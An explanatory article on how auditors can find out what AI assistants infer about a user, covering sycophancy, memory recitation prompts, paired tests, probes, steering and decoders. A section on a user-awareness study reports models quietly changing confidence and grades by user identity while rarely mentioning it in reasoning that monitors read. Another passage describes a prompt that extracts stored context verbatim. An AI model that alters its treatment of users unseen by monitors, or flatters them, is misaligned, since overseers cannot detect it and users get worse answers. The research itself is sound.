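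To test whether these assumptions affect behavior, the researchers trained probes to find them in the activations of two Llama models, then used steering to strengthen them. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support or validation made the answers more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers vaguer. Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy, such as accepting a user's wrong answer to a trivia question.

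This is good evidence that assumptions about a user's wishes contribute to sycophancy in personal advice, but weaker evidence that a model can report its own assumptions. Cheng and colleagues often trained probes for one model on scores from another. The larger Llama's scores produced better probes for the smaller Llama than the smaller model's own scores did. A capable model may simply be good at guessing what most models would assume from a message, without special access to its own activations.

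Asking an assistant about its assumptions can also change what an auditor is trying to measure. Models that stated their assumptions before answering could give more sycophantic answers. Marta should therefore get the advice first and ask about the assumptions afterward.

Cheng and colleagues think models learn these assumptions from conversations between people, who want different things from each other than from an AI. They asked one group what kind of support someone was seeking in a message to another person, and a second group what support they would expect if they asked an AI the same thing. For the Reddit posts, reassurance or empathy made up 68% of the first group's answers and 54% of the second's. For messages worded to seek validation indirectly, the figures were 94% and 58%.

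Part of the gap may come from the wording, since asking what people are "seeking" is different from asking what they "expect". Even with an AI, more than half of the answers favored reassurance or empathy. An assistant that assumes Marta wants comfort after a bad week could easily be right, but it does harm when it assumes the same about a question she wants answered honestly.

### Asking the assistant to recite its context

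Asking the model for a recitation differs from asking for an opinion because the model has a text to copy. In 2025, Willison used a prompt he had seen another user share that named four headings, including "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata", and told ChatGPT to reproduce everything under them "Complete and verbatim". The prompt worked only on a paid plan with the chat-history setting on.

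The output was easier to trace to past chats than an ordinary memory note. It placed him in Half Moon Bay and added that he had mentioned the town in chats about local elections, restaurants and pelicans between June and October 2024. If Marta's profile had a line like this about her budget, she would know where to look for the mistake.

The output also contains clues to how far a reader can trust it. One line broke down his past conversations by model, and the percentages add up to 99%, as rounded figures from a real count might. But another line listed him as active on two days in the last one day. Either the stored text contained this error or the model introduced it while copying, and a reader can't tell which from the recitation.

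A prompt like this also requires knowing the product's headings, and those that worked in 2025 may not exist in the current system. Even a perfect recitation covers only what is in the context at that moment, so it would omit a letter that the system fetches only for questions about money. Repeating the request in several new chats helps a little, since invented text is more likely to vary, but it won't reveal a passage that the model leaves out every time.

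Claude's search of past chats provides a better record. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools, it named one for searching conversations and one for fetching recent ones. The product displayed each use of these tools, so he could see when Claude was looking at earlier chats. This record comes from the software, so it doesn't rely on the model to describe itself. It shows what the system fetched, but the model may have ignored some of it.

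### Working out beliefs from ordinary answers

The alternative is to measure revealed beliefs, the attributes that the model's answers presuppose. Choi and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They add an ordinary question to the conversation, such as the one about what to wear to a wedding.
2. They sample several answers, because a model chooses its words partly at random.
3. They give each answer to a judge model, with a list of possible values and "none of the above", and ask which value the answer assumed. They repeat this with the options in different orders, because a judge may favor a position on the list.
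4. They average the judge's probabilities over all the answers and orders.

As a formula:

p(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ qᵢⱼ(a)

Here p(a) is the strength of the revealed belief that the attribute has the value a, such as "low income". N is the number of answers, m is the number of option orders, and qᵢⱼ(a) is the probability that the judge assigns to a for answer i with the options in order j.

Suppose an auditor adds "Which phone contract should I get?" to Marta's chat and samples two answers. One lists only the cheapest prepaid plans, and the other compares plans at several prices. The judge sees each answer twice, with the options in a different order each time. The numbers in this example are invented.

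| Answer | Option order | Low income | Middle | High | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plans only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cheapest plans only | 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Several prices | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Several prices | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |

"Low income" ranks highest, at 0.50. The auditor then asks the same question in a chat that contains nothing about Marta. If this baseline is 0.45, because the model recommends cheap plans to nearly everyone, then her messages raised the figure by only 0.05.

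Choi and colleagues would still count this as a belief, since they require a margin of only 0.01 over the baseline. For most of their data they used two answers per example, as in the table, but with ten option orders. If the second answer had also listed only cheap plans, the average would have been 0.75, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Such errors matter less in a training set of around 100,000 examples, where many of them can average out. An auditor who wants to know about Marta in particular needs many more answers.

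The added question can also bias the result, as it did when Llama wrote stories about its users. For real conversations, the researchers found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for the user's obituary. They sampled ten answers to each and kept a conversation only if the answers to both requests pointed to the same gender. These requests worked only for gender and only with the smaller Llama. Every question they tried with the larger model or for other attributes was heavily biased.

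Asking for a fact box is also close to asking directly, because the model has to fill in a line for gender. It may fill in "female" for Marta without assuming that she is a woman when it recommends clothes or phones. The judge can also add its own assumptions. If it associates lentils with poverty, it will treat any lentil recipe as evidence that the assistant believes the user has a low income, whatever led the assistant to suggest it.

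### Changing one detail

In a paired test, an auditor asks the same question twice, changing one detail about the user. For example, the auditor could make two copies of Marta's chat, remove the sentence about late rent from one, and ask about phone contracts in both. If the assistant repeatedly recommends cheaper contracts in the copy that mentions late rent, that sentence probably affected its recommendations. The auditor can learn this without asking the model to explain itself or working out what it believed.

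The same approach can test a stored memory. *ConMem* (2026) compares an answer written with the memory to one written without it. A judge model then assesses whether the memory made a material difference and whether its effect was useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Risky effects include those based on an unsupported or overgeneralized memory. The judge's input also includes the conversation behind the memory, so it could detect that Marta never said she was poor.

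*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether a model knows something about a user and whether it acts on that knowledge. In a control without memory, every model scored below 3% on the 1,000 knowledge questions, so guessing can't explain a good score. To test action, a judge compares each answer with one that the same model wrote without memory. Marta's assistant could pass the first test and fail the second if it correctly said that she works nights but then suggested an early breakfast after a late shift.

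Testing the effect of a trait, such as gender or age, is harder because an auditor has to choose how to convey it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of conveying traits to seven models. Four gave a typical name or stated the trait outright, either in the system's instructions or in the user's message. The other two used past conversations, either from real people or from a language model. The models answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical care, salaries and personal conflicts, giving about 10.5 million answers in total.

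The six cues gave different results on whether different groups get different answers, which is what an auditor wants to know. The answers still correlated strongly across cues, between 0.91 and 0.96, but much of that agreement probably comes from the questions. If a model tells nearly everyone with chest pain to see a doctor, its answers will correlate strongly however the researchers signal the user's gender.

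The researchers checked 24 combinations of task and trait for differences between groups that were unlikely to be due to chance. A name in the system's instructions produced such differences in one combination, and a trait stated in the user's message produced them in 20. Conversations from real people, the most natural cue, produced them in nine. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences with any other cue.

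Some results appeared only when the user stated the trait. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people and advised them to seek medical help more than 10 percentage points more often. An auditor who starts every question with "I am a 60-year-old woman" may therefore be measuring how models respond to that sentence, which most people don't write before asking about their salary.

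Weeber and colleagues tested older models and changed one trait at a time, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in two small open models and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The researchers sent 14.8 million questions about health, salaries and the law, and used names, past chats and explicit statements to signal that the user was Black or White, and male or female. To signal race, they also rewrote the questions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

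The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and a task. They found one cue that clearly favored a group and another that clearly disfavored it in eight of the nine combinations for race and eight of the nine for gender. An auditor who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about which group was favored 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

Answers can change when the model shows no sign of having inferred anything about the user. OLMo-2, one of the small models, never guessed that a user was Black from questions in AAVE. Yet its answers to those questions differed from its answers to questions in standard English by 4% to 8% on average, the largest dialect gaps of any model. It may have been responding to the grammar or vocabulary itself. In all nine combinations, the reading level of the text helped predict the answer.

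The most serious problem with using paired tests to read the user model is that they can show that a sentence affected the answer but not how. Suppose Marta's two chats differ in the sentence about late rent, and the answers differ too. The assistant may have concluded that she has a low income. But the word "rent" might also have steered it toward cheap products even if it assumed nothing about Marta, or the longer chat might have produced a shorter reply.

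The OLMo-2 result isn't conclusive, though, because Tonneau and colleagues measured the model's inferences by asking it directly. Direct asking missed a great deal in the larger Llama and could have missed something in OLMo-2. There is also some evidence that a model's own inferences affect its answers. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,200 higher to users it took to be Black than to those it took to be White, after the researchers accounted for signaled race and reading level. Signaled race itself made no clear difference.

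An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by testing several cues, including ones that real users give, and reporting each result separately. For Marta, the auditor might replace the late rent with an overdrawn account in one test and a missed phone bill in another. If every cue leads to cheaper recommendations, it becomes more likely that an assumption about her finances explains them. The auditor could also mention rent without any money trouble, to see whether the word alone has the same effect.

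### When the changed detail is a name

Some people are well known enough that a model recognizes them. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether Claude behaves differently when it can identify the user. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which puts the user's account email address in the context. They supplied 280 identities, each with an email address and a short memory file with a name and a profession or employer.

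The identities came in four groups of 70. The first represented the general population, and the second contained well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers. The third had the same employers as the second but ordinary invented names. The fourth contained celebrities from other fields, such as actors and athletes. Comparing the groups helps separate the effect of a recognizable name from that of an employer or of fame in general.

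Claude then worked on four tasks in which the user's identity shouldn't matter, with about 100 items each:

- It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality.
- It estimated its chance of solving very difficult exam questions.
- It graded another assistant's answers out of 10.
- It responded to requests that sounded harmful but might be innocent.

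Compared with the general population, famous people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident about solving the exam questions. Its grades fell by 0.11 points. It also reasoned in writing more often, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 in the borderline requests. Unknown people with the same employers also lowered its confidence and grades, but by less.

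These averages are small, but the effects for some people are much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment and think it was an accident of training.

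The team then tested 24 models from six families with Askell's identity and four controls, two with Anthropic addresses and two with ordinary ones. Compared with the ordinary addresses, her identity lowered confidence in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. It lowered grades in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the answer for grading, and the drop was significant in 13 or 12. No model showed a significant increase in either measure.

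However, the identities with the largest effect varied by model. In a full run of the 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. Auditors therefore can't assume that a name that affects one model's answers will affect another's.

The models rarely revealed any of this in their reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad behavior. In the main Claude runs, Zhong and colleagues examined 14,066 trials from the identities with the most extreme results. The reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 trials (0.84%) and the possibility of a test or evaluation in 213 (1.5%).

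A monitor that searched the reasoning for such remarks would therefore have missed nearly every case. A more careful search couldn't have done much better, because much of the effect doesn't seem to depend on the reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the drop in confidence for famous AI people was still 80% to 83% as large. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full text may have contained more such remarks, but that wouldn't explain why the effect persisted with reasoning off.

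Newer models mostly mention the user's identity less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 referred to it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the figure was below 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, whose answers still changed with the user's identity. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Reading the reasoning can still give an auditor leads, but the absence of any mention of the user is poor evidence that the user's identity didn't affect the answer.

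Marta isn't famous, and ordinary names made little difference to Claude's confidence. Her email address could still have an effect if it names her employer, as AI company addresses did for unknown people. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the kind of everyday advice she asks for, so the size of any effect on that advice is unknown.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Zhong and colleagues needed about 100 items per identity for each task because a model's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. If Marta asks the same question twice and the assistant recommends two different phone contracts, she has learned almost nothing about her profile.

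The number of answers she needs depends on the size of the effect. In the study, Claude used written reasoning on 19% of borderline requests from ordinary users. Suppose an auditor suspects that the rate is 24% for some other profile. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. With p₁ = 0.19 and p₂ = 0.24, the usual approximation is:

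n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.182) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,060

The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The auditor needs about 1,060 answers for each profile, or 2,120 in all. At 50 questions a day, that would take Marta six weeks.

Large effects are much easier to detect. When the user appeared to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Claude used reasoning on 51% of the borderline requests. An auditor could detect a rise from 19% to 51% with just over 30 answers per profile. A single user can therefore discover a large difference in treatment but will usually miss a small one, even if it affects millions of people.

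The choice of question can reduce noise. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, a user's average confidence rating varied by chance by about 0.45 percentage points over 100 items, while the rate of suspicious responses varied by about 2.8 points. Numerical answers also often carry more information than a yes or no, so Marta would do better to ask how much she should spend on a phone each month than whether she should buy a cheap one. Using the same questions for both profiles also removes some of the noise.

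She also has to keep the test from changing her profile. Hundreds of ordinary chats about phone prices could lead ChatGPT to infer that she worries about money. Temporary chats avoid this, and she can run half of them with her memories and half with the "Unpersonalized" option. This compares her whole profile with no profile, so it can't show whether the line about her budget was responsible. To find that out, she would have to remove the line and repeat the test. If she tests 20 lines this way, she should expect about one false alarm by chance.

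Researchers can automate thousands of questions through the interface companies provide for developers. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that these answers may differ from those in the consumer product, which adds its own instructions and filters. Researchers would also have to supply Marta's profile themselves, and her memory page may not contain all of it.

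## Can simple probes read the user model from activations?

A paired test can show that a sentence about late rent changed a recommendation, but it can't show whether the model inferred anything about Marta's income in producing it. An auditor who can download the model can look for that inference in its activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations.

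### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, the open Meta model that Chen and colleagues studied, each list contains 5,120 numbers. We call one of these lists h.

A probe for income with three classes has a table of weights, W, with one row per class, and three constants, b. It multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in a row, adds up the results and adds that row's constant, which gives the class a score, z. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

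z = Wh + b

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that h contained only two numbers, 2 and 1.

| Class | Weights | Constant | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1, 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37% |
| High | −1, 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 3% |

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on conversations whose users have known labels, records h each time, and adjusts W and b until the correct classes get high probabilities. The language model doesn't change. The researcher has to test the probe on conversations left out of training, because a classifier with more weights than examples can fit its training data perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Chen and colleagues trained their probes for socioeconomic status on 2,400 conversations, and each probe had 5,120 weights.

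The probe is deliberately simple because a large neural network might work out Marta's income itself from traces of her words in the activations. Its success would then reflect its own ability rather than what the assistant had inferred. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the activations is much less able to make that inference itself.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each class instead of using softmax, so the probabilities of low, middle and high need not add up to 100%. Holmov and colleagues used softmax for their 13 attributes. They had to leave out between 3 and 6 of the 44 classes, depending on the model, because the training data contained too few examples. Auditors will often have too few examples of rare groups as well.

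### Which activations the probe reads

Studies of user models usually read the activations at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only these activations can draw on the whole conversation.

Chen and colleagues used two kinds of probes. For their *reading probes*, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message and read the activations at its final token. The next word should be the attribute, so the model should gather information relevant to it at that point. Their *control probes* read the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, just before the model answers.

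Like a direct question, the added sentence may prompt an inference that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. A control probe avoids this, so it seems better for finding out what the model inferred in an ordinary chat.

The best layer to probe isn't known in advance, so Chen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and reported the highest accuracy on the held-out conversations. This probably inflates the reported accuracy slightly, because they used the same conversations to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy.

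### The first probes for user models

The researchers needed thousands of conversations with labeled users and couldn't find any, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat role-play them. In a typical prompt, they specified that the user was male and requested a conversation that reflected this. The 13,900 resulting conversations covered age (four groups), gender (two), education (three) and socioeconomic status (three). The reading probes identified the right group in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, and the control probes in 91% to 96%.

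Chen and colleagues then used the probes for steering. A probe's weights define a direction in the activations, v, and the researchers added a multiple of it while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h + Nv

They set the strength, N, to 8 and changed ten layers at once. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered once toward each of two contrasting groups, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the groups. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The claim that no direct flights to Hawaii were available came from this kind of edit.

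The probes that read the attributes slightly better were worse at steering the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they learned from activations recorded as the model prepared to carry out many different requests, which is closer to what steering has to influence.

A follow-up study, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to several open chatbots. It measured separately how a user's attributes change the activations and how changes in the activations alter the answer. Across 120 requests, editing the activations had the same effects as stating the user's attribute in the conversation. When the researchers gradually strengthened the representation of high socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items also changed gradually. They report consistent evidence of directions representing user attributes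 in the models they analyzed.

The probes were also tested on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. Without further training, they were right 89.5% of the time. This is encouraging because real people wrote the comments, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the gender balance of the comments and how well their words alone would predict gender.

### The words alone do almost as well

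The most serious objection to the original result is based on that comparison. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, using counts of single words, pairs of words, and sequences of two to four characters instead of activations. Garg then compared the classifier's accuracy with that of the published probes.

| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
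|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the whole conversation | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Words in the user's messages only | 98% | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the word counter's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below it. A high score therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 had inferred anything about its user. The activations contain information about the words, and a probe could learn to use that information much as Garg's classifier uses the words themselves.

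Some of the clues may have little to do with real people. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes. In the original paper, GPT-4 read the conversations and agreed with the assigned age group only 88% of the time, mostly because it mixed up neighboring groups, while a program that counts letters and words got 98%. The program had labeled examples to learn from and GPT-4 didn't, but it probably also picked up habits of the role-playing models that a reader wouldn't take as signs of age.

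Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that accuracy generally rises in deeper layers, which suggests that the probe isn't simply picking up the raw text. But the probe reads a single token, and in the early layers little information about previous words can have reached that token. Accuracy could rise with depth just because information about more of those words has reached it.

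Garg doesn't conclude that Llama 2 lacks a user model. The role-players wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute, so a word counter and a model that represents its user in detail should both score highly, and the test can't distinguish between them.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes judging each probe against two other scores. The *floor* is how well some simple, declared input predicts the attribute, such as word counts. The *ceiling* is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is:

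U = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe for income is 96% accurate, a classifier that uses only word counts is 94% accurate, and the best possible reader of the conversations would be 98% accurate. The probe closes half of the four-point gap between the word-count classifier and the best possible reader. Most of its 96% accuracy was available from word counts, without looking inside the model.

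This half is also sensitive to small changes in the results. In a test of 500 conversations, the probe gets only 10 more right than the word counter. If the word counter had got five more right, the floor would be 0.95 and the share would fall to a third. The real scores have the same problem. With the ceiling set at 1, Garg gets 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −1.17 for the education control probe, but advises comparing the raw accuracies instead because the floor is so close to the ceiling.

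The ceiling matters just as much when accuracy is low. Marta's two requests contain little evidence of her income, and even an ideal reader might be right only 65% of the time about people who send such messages. A probe that scored 60% on these messages could be recovering most of the information they contain about income.

Some probes for other subjects pass this test easily. One published probe, trained to recognize true statements about which number is larger, also recognized correct Spanish–English translations 97% of the time. A classifier that used only word counts, trained on the same statements, scored 49%. The words that helped with numbers were useless for translations, so the probe must have relied on something more general. A convincing test of a user-model probe would also use examples where the words that helped in training are no help.

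### Training on statements, testing on stereotypes

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticized the role-played conversations for conveying most attributes through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to study the effect of stereotypes separately. They trained their own probes only on short introductions in which the user either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old…") or gave no personal information, and they included an extra class for "no information".

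The researchers then tested the probes on 14,000 conversations built from templates, covering 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. Six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed the introduction. Some requests mentioned neutral things such as bread, and others mentioned things people associate with a group, such as miso soup.

A word counter trained on those introductions would not learn to connect miso soup with Asian users, because they never mention it. Yet when a conversation contained stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma 2 classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The connection had to come from the models. This doesn't fully settle whether the models inferred that the user was Asian, because a model might associate miso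 soup with Asia without inferring anything about the person who eats it.

When users asked directly about their own race, gender or another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Less direct requests could reveal more of these associations. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user's own cultural festival that included Korean street food and K-pop.

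Stating an attribute didn't always prevent stereotyping. When a user stated one gender but the conversation mentioned stereotypes of another, the Llama probe reported the stereotyped gender up to 38.6% of the time. The Gemma probe did worse, and for several groups it usually reported the stereotyped attribute instead of the stated one. If Marta tells her assistant that she has a middle income and then asks for cheap meals six times, it may still infer that her income is low.

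The probe readings could also misrepresent what the models had inferred. In neutral conversations, the age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child", and some of Gemma's other readings grew more random as the chat went on. All the probes had reached 100% accuracy on the introductions, so a perfect score on one kind of text doesn't guarantee accuracy on another.

### Real conversations are harder

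Templates and role-play both contain far more clues about the user than most chats do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on real conversations whose participants had described themselves, using PRISM and a larger collection from India and the USA. The probes beat the baselines in some later layers, but their performance was low. The best average F1 scores were around 0.40 with all the groups included and around 0.70 when the probe only had to separate two groups of equal size.

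The scores are probably low in large part because the conversations reveal little about these users, though the models may also not represent them clearly. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to read the PRISM conversations and choose each user's group, it clearly did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes.

The same study tested whether demographic groups get different advice. After each conversation, the models answered 50 questions in each of five areas, such as pay. Where average salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. A conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. Marta might therefore get a lower salary recommendation because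 her chat was about rent, even if the model doesn't represent her as poor.

### Does steering answer the objection?

Steering gives evidence that Garg's comparison can't explain away, because a word counter has no direction inside the model to steer along. Garg accepts this and presents the word-count floor as a complement to causal tests. Steering with the control probes worked on at least 28 of the 30 questions for every attribute, even though those probes predicted the attributes no more accurately than word counts did. These steering results are much better evidence of a user model than the probes' accuracies.

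Steering needs its own baseline because any large change to a model's activations can change what it writes. Holmov and colleagues use steering in random directions as the baseline and search the same range of strengths for every method.

Even a well-controlled edit leaves it unclear what the direction represents. The role-players probably had their poor users talk a lot about budgets and discounts, so a direction learned from those chats might represent "this user is poor" or cheap things in general. Adding either direction could make a model recommend lentils or say there are no direct flights. In the 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that as they increased the strength, the answers mentioned the user's group more and more, until they were malformed and contained only the group's name, so the edit was promoting a word, at least at high strength.

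Steering at moderate strength gave more useful results. Steering toward the user's stated group made that group the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, despite the conflicting stereotypes. But when users hadn't stated a group, steering toward "no information" made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often, so steering may be unable to remove an assumption even if it can replace one with another.

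Adding a direction to the model's activations also shows only what the model can be made to do. To find out what it does in an ordinary chat, an auditor should remove a signal that is already there.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this without a probe. They wrote matched pairs of five-turn conversations that followed the same outline, except that one contained cues to the user's race, gender or age and the other had neutral filler. Each conversation ended with a request for five movies. For each pair, they measured how far apart the activations were:

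s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ ÷ ‖A(request alone)‖

A is the vector of activations at the last token, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The researchers tested five models with 50 pairs for each of nine groups. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed every model's recommendations, while cues suggesting a White user changed none significantly. In those first two conditions, a larger s was associated with a larger shift in the recommended movies. The strongest correlation in the study, 0.87, was for Asian cues in Llama 3.

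They then averaged the differences for each attribute into a single direction, v, and removed it while the model wrote its recommendations:

h′ = h − αv(v · h)

Here v · h measures how much of the direction is present in h. Setting α to 1 removes it exactly, and higher values push it past zero. In conversations with both race and age cues, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B at α = 5 lowered the share of recommended movies with racial associations by 13 percentage points, or about two fewer such movies across three five-movie lists. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.1 points. On a broader measure of how far the recommendations shifted, removing the direction was up to nine times as effective for this model as telling it to ignore demographics. On Mistral 7B, that instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

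Removal was much less precise than these results suggest. The researchers targeted one attribute at a time in 18 settings. Content associated with that attribute fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute's content stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removal was most selective in Mistral, where removing the gender direction reduced gendered recommendations by 17 points and left racial ones almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing one attribute could also remove the other. An auditor who used this method to test the effect of Marta's inferred gender might alter her inferred age as well.

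Yan and colleagues say they can't separate a demographic representation from the topics that come with it, and they don't claim that the models first infer who the user is. Their experiment traces a path from cue to activations to answer, but the activations along that path could represent only topics. A useful further test would have Marta request the same cheap meals for a friend. The signal should weaken if it represents the user and stay about the same if it represents cheap food.

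### Reading the output probabilities instead

Before training a probe, an auditor can check whether the model's output already reveals what it has inferred about the user. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose, and these probabilities can contain information that the written answer doesn't show.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) demonstrated this on a logic task. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But it favored YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by the gap between the scores for YES and NO gave an AUC of 0.887. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen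 invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the activations reached 0.964. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.980 for the score gap and 0.989 for the probe.

The small model's main problem was a poorly placed cutoff between YES and NO. Choosing a better cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to activations.

These were logic problems, so the result doesn't show that probabilities would match probes for gender or income. The 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues is the closest evidence for user attributes. They added the same unfinished sentence that reading probes use and compared the probabilities of the words for each group. Both methods detected the influence of stereotypes that didn't appear in direct answers. The probabilities also tracked some stated facts. At the end of neutral conversations, every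 model gave the user's stated socioeconomic group the highest probability at least 99% of the time, though for gender the figure was only 69% for Gemma.

Output probabilities have an advantage over probes because they don't require a classifier trained on labeled conversations, which could learn patterns in GPT-3.5's writing. The model's defaults can still mislead, as the small model's preference for YES did, so an auditor should compare Marta's conversation with neutral ones. The added sentence has the same drawback as in a reading probe.

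### When someone else takes over the chat

People share phones and accounts, so a user model can accurately describe someone other than the current user. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025) used age probes to measure how quickly the latent user model changes. It trained probes for four age groups on Llama 3.2 3B, using 600 of the role-played conversations from Chen and colleagues, and read them at layer 20.

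Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 96 conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In half of them, someone announced the change (for example, a child goes to bed and his mother takes over), and the probe's reading switched to the new group almost immediately. When nobody announced it, the switch took zero to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age.

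Garg's objection applies here too. A new user uses different words, so a word counter applied to the latest messages would also switch quickly. The probe detected adolescents fastest, with no delay even when the change was unannounced. This could be an artifact of the probe, since a conversation that mixes a child's messages with an adult's may look like a teenager's. In one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the probe still classified the user as adolescent after several messages.

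When asked to name the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the probe showed. Steering the model toward the correct group made its answers more accurate. An auditor could therefore get two different age groups for the same user, depending on whether they asked the model or used the probe.

If the quick switch also happens in real chats, sharing a phone affects the latent user model only briefly but can affect stored memory for much longer. When Marta's nephew borrows her phone to ask about dinosaurs, the activations may reflect a child within a message or two, and they will reflect Marta again once she opens a new chat. But any note the assistant saves from his questions will stay in her stored memory until someone removes it.

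## Can trained decoders say what the model believes, and can edits test it?

A researcher has to choose in advance the one attribute a probe will detect and provide labeled examples of it. If Marta's assistant has assumed that she lives alone, a probe for income won't show it. Decoders are language models that read another model's activations, and researchers can ask them questions in ordinary English, such as "What does the model think this user does for a living?" They can use the same decoder to ask about her job, her household or her health.

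A decoder can produce a convincing answer even when the activations don't support it. Researchers therefore also edit the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes as the decoder's answer predicts.

### How Transluce trained its decoder

Choi and colleagues used a method called LatentQA, and much of the work went into the training data. They needed many cases in which they knew what the subject model, the one under inspection, had assumed about its user. They started with 80 user attributes, from gender to exercise frequency, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated instructions that reveal it, such as a line telling the model that the user exercises a few times a month. For each attribute, they also generated user questions whose answers depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day.

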